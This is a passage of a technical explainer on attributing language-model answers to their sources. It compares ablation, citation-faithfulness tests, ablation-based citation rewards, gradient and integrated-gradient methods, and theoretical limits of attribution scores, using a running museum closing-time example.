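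Many operations meet both conditions and still give different predictions. Of these, *Explaining by Removing* finds the best theoretical justification for averaging over what the missing inputs could have been:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

Here f is the model's prediction, S is the set of inputs that remain, and x_S is their values. The formula replaces the removed inputs with values that are likely given the remaining ones, and averages the resulting predictions. The paper proves that no other rule is consistent with both the laws of probability and the real distribution of the data.

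In the museum example, a program would remove Source 1, have a generator write many plausible replacement sentences, and run the model on each version. This requires a good generator and multiplies the number of runs. It may also leave Source 1's score near zero, because a generator given two other sources with 9 pm will often write 9 pm again.

The average can even credit a source that the model ignores. Suppose only Source 5 remains, which is about popular Friday evenings. A generator might then fill the gaps with late closing times more often than it otherwise would. This would make "At nine in the evening" more probable, and Source 5 would get the credit for what the generator inferred from it. *Explaining by Removing* acknowledges this drawback and suggests that other operations may be preferable for understanding the model's own mechanism.

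A program can avoid the problem by drawing replacements independently of the remaining sources. But it might then insert a sentence from another museum's website, giving 5 pm, next to two sources that give 9 pm. The score would then include the effect of the contradiction on the model's output.

The contradictory context is an example of a more general problem. An ablated input may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. A common objection to such inputs is that nobody can tell whether a prediction changed because information was removed or because the input became strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the cause is clear for a given model, because someone replaced part of the input and the prediction changed. They think a stronger objection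 is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, whereas its behaviour on strange inputs depends largely on chance factors such as the random numbers with which its training began.

They give the example of a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. If an engineer removes a word by replacing it with a mask (a placeholder token), every ablated input is just the mask. Each word's score is then the model's prediction for that word minus its prediction for the mask. But the mask never occurs in the training examples, so they don't determine what the model predicts for it, and every score includes an arbitrary number.

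To compare ways of removing words, Hase and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks with ten random starts each. They removed the same randomly chosen words (20, 50 or 80 per cent of the text) in five ways and recorded how far accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced the words with the mask token or blocked attention to them. Deleting the words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did, and setting their internal numbers to zero lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than masking did.

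Despite its theoretical appeal, averaging over plausible replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operation. Hase and colleagues take a large fall in accuracy as a sign that the inputs are out-of-distribution, but accuracy may also fall here because a generator can write an ordinary sentence with a different meaning. The model may then classify the new sentence correctly and still be marked wrong, because its prediction is compared with the original label.

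Their remedy is to train the model on ablated inputs too, by adding to each batch a second copy of every example with the same correct answer but most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. It raised accuracy on ablated inputs by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the operations they retested almost disappeared.

Training on ablated inputs also changed how large removal effects appeared. Hase and colleagues measured comprehensiveness, the average fall in the probability of the model's answer when the words ranked most important are removed. On one set of yes-or-no questions, a simple search for influential words scored 55.8 points on an ordinary model and 31.6 on one trained with ablated inputs. The researchers argue that high scores were easier to get when the ablated inputs were unfamiliar to the model.

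The main drawback is having to train the model again. This is practical for BERT but rarely for a large language model, and customers who use a model through a company's interface can't do it at all. Retraining also produces a new model, whose scores don't explain the old model's answers.

The ranking of operations may differ for newer models. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested a model with 0.8 billion parameters that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the attribution method with the highest comprehensiveness scored 0.664 with words deleted and 0.598 with words replaced by a mask. The paper is a preprint and the comparison used 100 instances, so the exact difference should not carry much weight.

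When the program removed words in random order, comprehensiveness was 0.195 with deletion and 0.297 with masking, so masking apparently disturbed the model even when the words didn't matter much. Masking also reduced the gap between the method's ranking and a random one from 0.469 to 0.301. Delaunay attributes the harm to the mask's absence from the original training of models of this kind. BERT's original training, by contrast, consisted largely of guessing masked words. Masking may therefore suit BERT, while deletion may suit most current language models.

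Both studies removed individual words, which often leaves broken sentences. Deleting a whole document should be less disruptive, since a model that answers from search results normally receives varying numbers of them. Deleting a single sentence falls in between. If a page reads "The museum is open on Fridays. It closes at 9 pm", removing the first sentence leaves it unclear what "It" refers to. The first sentence's score then includes the effect of making the second unclear.

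An empty context can also mislead. A model instructed to answer only from the sources may reply that it has no information, even if the closing time is stored in its weights. The instructions then make the original answer improbable, and someone using this run to check for in-weight knowledge would wrongly conclude that there was none.

When retraining is impossible, an engineer can still compute the scores with both deletion and masking to check whether the ranking holds, which roughly doubles the number of runs. Removing random sources of similar length takes less compute and gives a baseline for the disturbance that removal itself causes. The ablated inputs may still be unlike the model's training data, but if a source ranks first under both operations and scores well above the random baseline, its rank is less likely to be an artifact of how it was removed.

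### The same claim in other words

A removal score can also be high when the source had no effect on what the model claimed. The function f is the probability of the exact original response, so it falls when removing the source shifts probability to any other response, even one that means the same thing.

The error can be large, as with Source 4. Suppose that with all five sources the model gives "At nine in the evening" a probability of 0.98 and "9 pm" a probability of 0.01. Without Source 4, these become 0.02 and 0.97. The log-probability of the original response falls by 3.9, which would make Source 4 look like the basis of the answer. Yet the total probability of the two responses is 0.99 in both cases, so the model is still as likely to give nine o'clock as the closing time.

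The score still correctly measures what removal changes. Someone who wants to know why an application writes times in words needs to find Source 4. But it is a mistake to read the score as a statement about the fact.

Long responses can make this mistake more likely, because their log-probability is a sum over tokens. Imagine a response of 40 tokens, only one of which gives the hour. Removing a source that affects the tone might lower the log-probability of 30 tokens by 0.2 each, for a total of 6. Removing the source that provides the hour might lower the log-probability of that one token by 4. The source that affects the tone would rank first, even though removing it would not change any fact in the response.

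One remedy is to score only the words that carry the claim. Cohen-Wang and colleagues allow any continuous stretch of the response to be scored, so an engineer could select just "nine". This requires no additional runs, but somebody has to choose the words. The score also still depends partly on wording. Without Source 4, a model might write "9" after "At", and the probability of "nine" would fall even though the hour was the same.

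For short answers, a program can add up the probabilities of several wordings:

$$f_{\text{claim}}(v) = \sum_{R' \in W} p(R' \mid \text{ABLATE}(C, v), Q)$$

W is a list of responses that make the same claim, such as "At nine in the evening", "9 pm" and "21:00". The program has to score every response on the list for every ablation. The larger problem is that the list will be incomplete, so if the model switches to a wording that isn't on it, the sum over W falls even though the claim hasn't changed. When the response is a paragraph long, nobody could list all the equivalent versions.

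Trinh and colleagues avoid the problem by counting a passage as important if it helps the model reach the right answer, not if it merely changes the "surface form or likelihood" of the response. This is simple with their multiple-choice questions, because the model only has to pick an option. Other uses require a reference answer for every question, and real users' questions usually don't come with one.

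Accuracy is also a coarse measure. If removing a source lowers the probability of the right option from 0.98 to 0.60, the model still picks it and accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy can't help trace an error either. If the model answers "eight" because it misread a source, and would answer "seven" without it, both answers are wrong, so accuracy shows no effect even though the source caused the mistake. An engineer can detect this effect by comparing the new answer with the original one instead of with the correct one.

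For open-ended responses, researchers can let the model write new responses under each ablation and count how many make the original claim. This handles unexpected wordings but takes far more computation. With 32 ablations and 20 responses for each, the model has to write 640 responses. The counts also vary by chance. If the model would make the claim half the time, the share that make it in a sample of 20 has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. A person or another model also has to judge whether each new response makes the same claim as the original, and mistakes in those judgements will affect the scores.

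## Support: whether a source backs the answer

To decide whether two responses make the same claim, a judge compares two texts. Corroborative attribution requires the same comparison, except that one of the texts is a source. Worledge and colleagues describe both corroborative and contributive attribution with four components:

- The attributable unit z is the piece of the output that needs a source. They write it as (x, y, i, j), where x is the question, y is the output, and i and j mark where the piece begins and ends.
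- The domain D is the collection that sources may come from, such as retrieved pages, training data or the web.
- The evaluator v is a function that scores a source s for a unit z.
- The cutoff α is the lowest score that counts.

If Z is the set of units, the attributions are all the pairs of a unit and a source that reach the cutoff:

$$\mathcal{A} = \{(z, s) \mid z \in Z,\ s \in D,\ v(z, s) \ge \alpha\}$$

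In their main example, someone asks for the diameter of the moon and the model answers "3,475 kilometers", which is one unit. Longer answers need dividing, and a poor division can leave the important part without a source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, a paper on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model is given retrieved documents to answer from. The question was how long a character called Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer had citations for the word "novel" and for the title, which was already in the question, but none for "three months".

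### From matching words to entailment

A corroborative evaluator returns 1 if the source backs the unit and 0 if it doesn't. Worledge and colleagues list three common ones:

- Exact match returns 1 if the unit appears word for word in the source.
- Valid paraphrase returns 1 if the unit, written as a full sentence, restates something in the source without changing the conditions under which it is true.
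- Textual entailment returns 1 if the unit follows logically from the source.

A page that describes the moon as "3475 km across" fails exact match but passes the other two. If a page says the earth's diameter is 12,742 kilometers and the moon's is 9,267 kilometers less, it supports the answer only by entailment, because the reader has to subtract. Exact match can also accept irrelevant pages, such as one about a railway 3,475 kilometers long. In the museum example, exact match would find no support, because no source contains the words "At nine in the evening".

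Entailment is less strict in ordinary language than in logic. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose a practical test for the ordinary kind in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, as part of a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources. Under this test, a source P supports a statement s if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s".

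The statement must first make sense on its own. In one example, a system responds "he was 25 years old" to a question about George Harrison. The judge expands this to the full claim that Harrison was 25 when his album "Wonderwall Music" came out. The source gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, so a listener who does the subtraction will agree that the source supports the claim. The judge must also know when the system made the statement, because whether a claim such as "he died over 15 years ago" is true depends on the date.

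In the museum example, the full claim is that the museum closes at nine in the evening on Fridays. We can correctly put "according to Source 2" in front of that claim, but not "according to Source 5." The test doesn't measure whether the source is right. If the museum has changed its hours since Source 2 was written, the answer is wrong but still attributable to Source 2. Rashkin and colleagues recommend assessing the quality of sources separately.

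Judges can disagree about how much outside knowledge to allow. In one example from the paper, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the judge has to know that these three films make up the trilogy.

### Evaluators with and without a model

A corroborative evaluator takes only the unit and the source, so support doesn't depend on the model that wrote the answer. Even a page published after the model's training can support the answer. But the result can vary with the judge, because people and automatic checkers bring different background knowledge.

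A contributive evaluator does need the model. Worledge and colleagues define two, and both compare the model with one trained without the source s. One measures the change in loss, the quantity that training minimises. For a language model, the loss is normally the negative log-probability of the text. This evaluator has the weakness described in the previous section, that the probability of one wording can change while the claim stays the same.

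The other evaluator compares meanings. The model trained without s answers the question again, and its new answer y′ takes the place of a source in a corroborative evaluator:

$$v_{\text{CCO}}(z, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v_{\text{corr}}(z, y') = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The source s contributed if the new answer no longer backs the old one. Suppose the evaluator used to check this is entailment. If the new answer is "At least 3,000 kilometers", s contributed, because the old answer's exact figure doesn't follow from it. But s did not contribute if the new answer is "3,475,000 meters", which is the same length as the old one. With exact match as the evaluator, s would count as contributing in both cases.

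Because entailment works in only one direction, a source can change the answer without counting as contributing. If the original answer were "At least 3,000 kilometers" and the answer without the source were "3,475 kilometers", the new answer would entail the original. The source would then not count, even though removing it made the answer more precise.

The same construction works for sources in the context if we delete a source instead of retraining the model. Without Source 4, the museum model answers "9 pm", which still entails nine in the evening, so the style instruction no longer counts as mattering to the answer. Deleting Source 1 alone still has no effect, so comparing meanings corrects for differences in wording but not for repetition across sources.

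### Four combinations

A source can support an answer without contributing to it, and contribute without supporting it, which gives four cases.

| | The source contributed | The source did not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **It supports the answer** | The model reads that the museum closes at 9 pm and answers nine. | The model learned the hour in training, answers nine, and then cites a page that agrees. |
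| **It does not support the answer** | A page gives 8 pm as the last admission; the model takes this for the closing time and answers eight. | A page describes the museum's popular Friday evenings; the model answers nine without using it. |

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Only grounded use, where the model reads the hour and reports it, meets both conditions. A citation to the misread page is not faithful, even though the page caused the answer, so their definition of faithfulness is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's.

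They use the term post-rationalisation for when a model answers from memory and adds a citation afterwards. Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and a document that names Berlin. The model might take the answer from the document, or it might answer from memory and then pick a document that agrees. The response and the citation are identical either way, so comparing the texts can't distinguish the two cases. A model that only searches for its answer word might even cite a document about Berlin's nightlife, which neither supports the answer nor contributed to it.

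### How systems attach citations

Some systems answer first and search for evidence afterwards. In RARR, as Worledge and colleagues describe it, a model answers a question, Google Search returns five pages, and a model checks whether extracts from them give the same answer. Those pages were not in the context when the model answered, so it cannot have read the answer there. Other systems retrieve documents before answering but run a separate search for the citations, which may find a document the model used, but only by coincidence. Wallat and colleagues consider citations from both designs unfaithful from the start.

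A model can also write the citations as part of its answer. *VeriCite* (2025) uses a prompt that numbers the passages and tells the model to "Cite at least one passage in each sentence." A model that follows this instruction will cite a passage even for a sentence that came from memory. In a separate check, a model answers yes or no to whether a passage helps answer the question. A passage can be helpful even if the answer didn't come from it.

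Command R+, Cohere's model for answering from documents, predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite. It then writes the answer twice, first without citations and then with them. Wallat and colleagues chose it for their experiment because they expected citations written by the answering model to be more faithful than those found by a later search.

### Whether models use what they cite

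Wallat and colleagues gave Command R+ questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions, with five Wikipedia passages each. They took a short phrase the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and ran the model again. The phrase supports nothing on its own, so they treated a citation to the altered document as a sign that the model had matched words.

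The model cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases when that document was chosen at random. The rate was 57 per cent for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 per cent for documents it had already cited for something else.

These rates have no baseline for how often the model would have cited the documents anyway. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a baseline. For retrieved passages that the model had not cited, the baseline is zero, because removing the planted words restores the original context. For passages it had already cited for another sentence, the baseline depends on the scoring. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the baseline is 100 per cent, and planting lowered the rate by 10 to 21 points. If only citations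 for the chosen claim count, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points.

When Khan and Bhuyan planted words from a model's answer in a passage it had not cited, the citation moved to that passage in 14.0, 14.8 and 9.1 per cent of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9 per cent on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they copied four words of the answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

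Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained, by reinforcement learning, to search for information and answer correctly. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The experiment could have detected a change of about seven points but might have missed a smaller one. They point out that the training reward depended on the answers and the searches, not on whether the model cited the right passage.

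A citation may move for reasons other than post-rationalisation. As Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, the altered passage does contain the words of the claim, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The answer may also still come from the article about Ledger, which remains in the context. The experiment shows that a few words can determine which passage the model cites, but it does not show where the answer came from.

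Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested where an answer came from by changing the facts, as suggested earlier for the museum's closing time. They picked a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. They classified the claim as coming from memory if the model repeated the original number and from the context if it gave the false one. For example, one model read passages that dated the first iPhone to 1967 and reported that year.

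Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of claims from memory rose from 1.2 per cent in the smallest model to 13.3 per cent in the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. It was 15.7 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100 per cent of the claims from memory carried a citation. One answer dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977 and cited three passages, although the date in the edited text was 1952.

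The percentages depend on how the researchers edited the passages. At first they left the titles unchanged, so a model could still read the original date there. Correcting this lowered the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent. The rate was also lower when the new date was two to five years off (4.6 per cent) than when it was more than a century off (16.3 per cent). Abbas and colleagues therefore describe the quantity as resistance to contradicting evidence. They add that rejecting an impossible date is good behaviour.

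Like the museum edit, this test is limited because a contradiction may change whether the model relies on the passage or on what it learned in training. The same Qwen model could give the original number without any context for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. With the unedited passages, it could have used the passage, its training, or both.

Abbas and colleagues then tried to identify which claims came from memory using automatic entailment checkers. They measured success by the probability that a checker would rank a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the context, so 0.5 is chance. Their main checker averaged 0.51 over the six models, and three others did little better. In their explanation, a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the checker finds support.

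That explanation fits ordinary passages but not this experiment. The edit had removed the original number from every passage, so none of the citations for claims from memory could support that number. An accurate checker would have flagged all of these citations, so the result shows that these checkers often miss a wrong date. Support checks also cannot detect post-rationalisation, a separate problem that would remain even if the checkers were perfect.

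Researchers can examine the decision to cite more directly by looking inside the model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers each question twice, once with a document that contains the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. The researchers copied internal values from one run into the other, one part of the network at a time. After each change, they recorded whether the model was more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

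The decision to cite relied heavily on whether the name in the question, here "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The internal values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss also strengthened the parts of the network involved in citing by a factor of 1.2, which restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations and hardly changed the answers. They conclude that the decision to cite may run in parallel with answering. But they studied one model with one document at a time, and they did not trace how it produced the answers, so the two processes may overlap.

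### Training citations by ablation

If models don't reliably cite what they used, developers could reward them for doing so. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, take the reward from ablation. For a statement r that cites the sentences E from the context C, they add two quantities. The drop, log p(r | C) − log p(r | C ∖ E), measures whether the cited sentences are necessary. The hold, log p(r | E) − log p(r | C), measures whether they are sufficient. The terms with the full context cancel, which leaves

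$$\text{Reward}(E) = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

Chuang and colleagues start with LongCite-8B, a model that other researchers had trained to cite. For each statement, the model proposes ten citations, about five of them distinct on average, and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. The researchers then fine-tune the model to prefer these citations to its original ones. The selected citations tend to be longer, so they pad shorter originals with random nearby sentences. Without this padding, the model learned to cite too much.

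The method chooses each citation after the model has written the statement. The citation can still be faithful, because the choice depends on how the sources affect the statement's probability.

On a benchmark of questions about long documents, GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported the statements. The combined score for precision and recall rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection alone, 77.9 with fine-tuning alone, and 79.1 with both. The gain shows that sentences with a high ablation reward also tend to support the statement. Chuang and colleagues want citations to identify the sources a model uses, but this benchmark measures support, so the gain is not direct evidence that the citations do so.

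One objection is that the reward misses the same things removal misses. The museum formulas show what these are. The table gives the reward for several possible citations, first for a model that doesn't know the closing time and then for one that learned it in training.

| Cited sources | Closing time not known | Closing time known from training |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Sources 1 to 3 | 2.08 | −0.03 |
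| Sources 1 to 4 | 3.03 | 0.03 |
| Source 4 | −2.08 | 0.03 |
| Source 5 | −3.03 | −0.03 |

If the model doesn't know the closing time, the reward handles repetition better than leave-one-out does. Citing Sources 1 to 3 together earns 2.08. Citing Source 1 alone earns slightly less than zero, but far more than citing the irrelevant Source 5, because Source 1 is sufficient for the answer. However, adding Source 4, the style instruction, to Sources 1 to 3 earns the highest reward, even though that instruction doesn't help a reader check the closing time.

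If the model knows the hour, Source 1 and Source 5 earn the same reward, so training would not favour the source that supports the answer. Only the style instruction makes a difference. The reward also cannot show which of several sufficient sources the model used, for the same reason that no other summary of ablations can.

How much this matters depends on how often the model already knows the answer. The benchmark includes long government reports, which a model is unlikely to have memorised in every detail. It also includes HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions, which a model is more likely to be able to answer from its training. Selection by reward still raised the score on HotpotQA from 64.1 to 68.8, so the blind spots did not cancel the benefit.

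Abbas and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the reward can identify claims from memory. They calculated its two parts, necessity and sufficiency, for their claims and scored them in the same way as the entailment checkers. Necessity averaged 0.59 and sufficiency 0.67, against 0.79 for the best method they tried, which compares the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the context. This is only indirect evidence about SelfCite, because they did not test its trained model and their labels record which claims survived a contradiction. A more direct test would change the dates in the passages and compare how LongCite-8B cites before and after SelfCite training.

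## Gradients: how sensitive the output is

A gradient measures how the output responds to very small changes in the sources, without removing any of them as ablation does. A program can compute it for all the sources at once.

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that may be thousands long. Let F be the log-probability of the response. The gradient of F with respect to a token's embedding contains one rate of change for each number in the list. If the rate for one number is 0.3, raising that number by 0.01 raises F by about 0.003. Software computes the rates by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output through each layer to the input. Developers also use backpropagation to train models, but they take gradients with respect to the weights instead. Those gradients can also help trace an output to training examples.

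Gradient saliency turns these rates into scores. A source usually has many tokens, so someone has to reduce thousands of rates to one number. One way is to take a norm, a measure of their overall size. As a baseline for AttriBoT, Liu and colleagues use the square root of the sum of squares:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{t \in s} \lVert \nabla_{e_t} F \rVert^2}$$

Here eₜ is the embedding of token t. The score is the fastest rate at which F can change when the embeddings of source s's tokens shift slightly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who also use gradients as a baseline, add up the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead. A norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the source makes the response more or less probable. It also tends to favour long sources, because including another token can never lower it.

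Gradient times input keeps the sign. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as multiplying each number in a token's embedding by the corresponding number in its gradient. Adding up the products over a source's tokens estimates how much F would fall if the source's embeddings shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant as they shrink.

### Sensitivity and contribution

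The size of an input's gradient doesn't measure how much that input contributes to the output. For example, let f = 10x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 5, so that f = 6. The gradients are 10 and 1, so the output is ten times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. But setting x₁ to zero lowers f by only 1, while setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5. Comparing the gradients shows that a change of 0.01 has more effect when made to x₁, but not that most of the 6 came from x₂.

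Gradient times input gives 1 and 5 here, the same as the contributions. They match because f is linear, so its rates of change are the same everywhere.

Gradients and gradient times input can both miss an input's contribution. The function f = min(x, 1) rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, but setting x to 0 lowers f from 1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the same function, written as a very small neural network, to argue that gradients fail a basic requirement: if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature should get a nonzero score.

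Language models saturate too, if only because a probability can't exceed 1. With all five sources, the museum model's logit is 4, where a small change in the logit changes the log-probability by only 0.018 times as much. Sources 1 to 3 together add 6 to the logit, so the estimated drop in log-probability from removing them is 6 times this slope, or 0.11. The actual drop is 2.11. Source 4 adds 1 to the logit, so its estimated drop is 0.018, and the actual drop is 0.030. The estimate is therefore worst for the sources with the largest effect.

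### Integrated gradients

To deal with saturation, Sundararajan and colleagues measure the gradient at many points between the input x and a baseline x′ that represents absence. Suppose that a number α moves all the inputs together, from x′ when α = 0 to x when α = 1. By the chain rule, the rate at which f changes with α is a sum with one term per input: the distance that input travels times its gradient at the current point. Integrating along the path gives the total change:

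$$f(x) - f(x') = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The term for input i is its integrated gradient. The scores therefore add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the scores.

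For min(x, 1) at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the path runs through the points 2α as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so its integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the drop in output when x is removed.

Completeness guarantees this agreement when there is one input, but with several it fixes only the sum of the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients give x₁ the full score of 1 and x₂ nothing, because x₁ is the smaller input along the whole path. The Shapley value gives each input one half. Removing either input lowers the output by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between integrated gradients and the Shapley value here "somewhat subjective".

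| Function and input | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Loss on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x₁ + x₂ at (0.1, 5) | 10 and 1 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 |
| min(x, 1) at 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Integrated gradients can also give credit to repeated sources. Suppose that Sources 1 to 3 could fade in gradually, and that the museum model's logit rose by 6 times their combined strength until that strength reached one full source. With all three fully present, the logit would be flat, so each source would have a gradient of zero and a leave-one-out score of zero. But as the three faded in together from the baseline, the logit would rise for the first third of the path and then stay flat. Integrated gradients would give each source 6 × 1/3 = 2, the same as its Shapley value. A real model may respond differently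 to partly present sources, so the two values may not match.

The scores also depend on the baseline. In the linear example, moving the baseline for x₂ from 0 to 4 would cut its contribution from 5 to 1, the same as x₁'s. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and produces an output near zero, such as a black image for an object-recognition model. For text they use embeddings filled with zeros, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, though they acknowledge that this isn't a valid input to a text model. With this baseline, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real context and its output on a context of zeros, which may not equal the effect of deleting the text.

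A program replaces the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximated the integral to within 5 per cent, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the scores add up to the right total and using more points if they don't. For a short context, this takes more computation than ablation, since leave-one-out needs only six runs for the museum's five sources.

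### When a gradient predicts a removal

A single gradient estimates a removal effect well if the output is nearly linear over the whole step from present to absent. For one input that moves a distance h, the error is at most Mh²/2, where M is the largest magnitude of the second derivative along the way. Halving the step would reduce this bound to a quarter, but the step from a word to its absence can't be halved. Even replacing "9" with "8" is a jump between two embeddings with no word in between, and deleting a word also shifts every later token to a new position.

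Liaw and colleagues estimate removal effects with a series in which the gradient is only the first term, and they warn that an estimate based on this term alone can be too low. In their small test, the passage that contained the answer had the largest gradient, but it was easy to pick out because the other passages were about unrelated matters such as a pastry and a lantern festival.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the effects of removing several sources often roughly add up. Gradients can be unreliable even when the effects add up. Take f = min(2x₁, 1) + min(2x₂, 1) with both inputs at 1. Removing either input lowers f by 1 and removing both lowers it by 2, so the effects add up exactly, yet both gradients are zero. This can happen because the gradient describes the effect of slightly reducing a source that is fully present, whereas additivity concerns contexts in which each source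 is either present or absent.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effects of a chosen set of interventions within some tolerance. Validity applies to the interventions themselves; for masking, it requires that the model was trained on masked contexts. The paper argues that gradient methods fail the agreement condition, because people ask about larger changes than a gradient describes, and that perturbation methods fail the validity condition. Integrated gradients account for the whole change, but they use gradients at points that correspond to no real text, so they may not meet the validity condition either.

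### The sanity checks of 2018

Researchers first used many of these methods on images, where the scores form a saliency map that highlights pixels. They often judged the maps by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed how misleading visual judgment can be. It used two tests that any explanation of a trained model should pass.

One test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down. This destroys what the model has learned, so a map that explains the model should change. The other test trains a second model on the same images with the labels shuffled, until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. A map that reflects the relation between images and labels should differ between the two models.

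Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map when the weights were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without a trained model.

The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients were mixed. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps, because both methods multiply by the input. But the signs of the scores changed, and the signed rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost at once. A person looking only at the brightness of the map could have missed this.

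A later paper, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), also found that the results of methods that leave gradients unmodified during backpropagation change when the model's weights are randomized. Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement, because a method that scored inputs by an arbitrary formula based on the weights would also pass without showing which inputs mattered.

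### What complete scores cannot reveal

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete, and people often use such scores to infer what would happen if an input changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this inference can fail to improve on guessing. They cite a clinical-trial analysis in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

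Three functions with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2 illustrate the problem:

- min(x, 1) is flat at x = 2.
- x/2 is rising there.
- A function that climbs from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 1 at x = 2, is falling there.

All three functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in each case. The score doesn't show whether a slightly larger x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

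The general theorem covers models with many inputs. It assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. The class of possible models must include models that combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can. The baseline must also include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

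Under these conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both. Suppose that a user wants to decide between two behaviours, such as "flat" and "rising", from the score alone. Whatever rule the user adopts,

$$\text{true positive rate} + \text{true negative rate} \le 1$$

A coin flip also reaches 1. The two rates are worst cases over all the models that fit each description, so the theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that the scores are useless for every trained network.

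Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance. For a family of simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at the input at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and tested how well attribution methods predicted whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and a Shapley method were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images.

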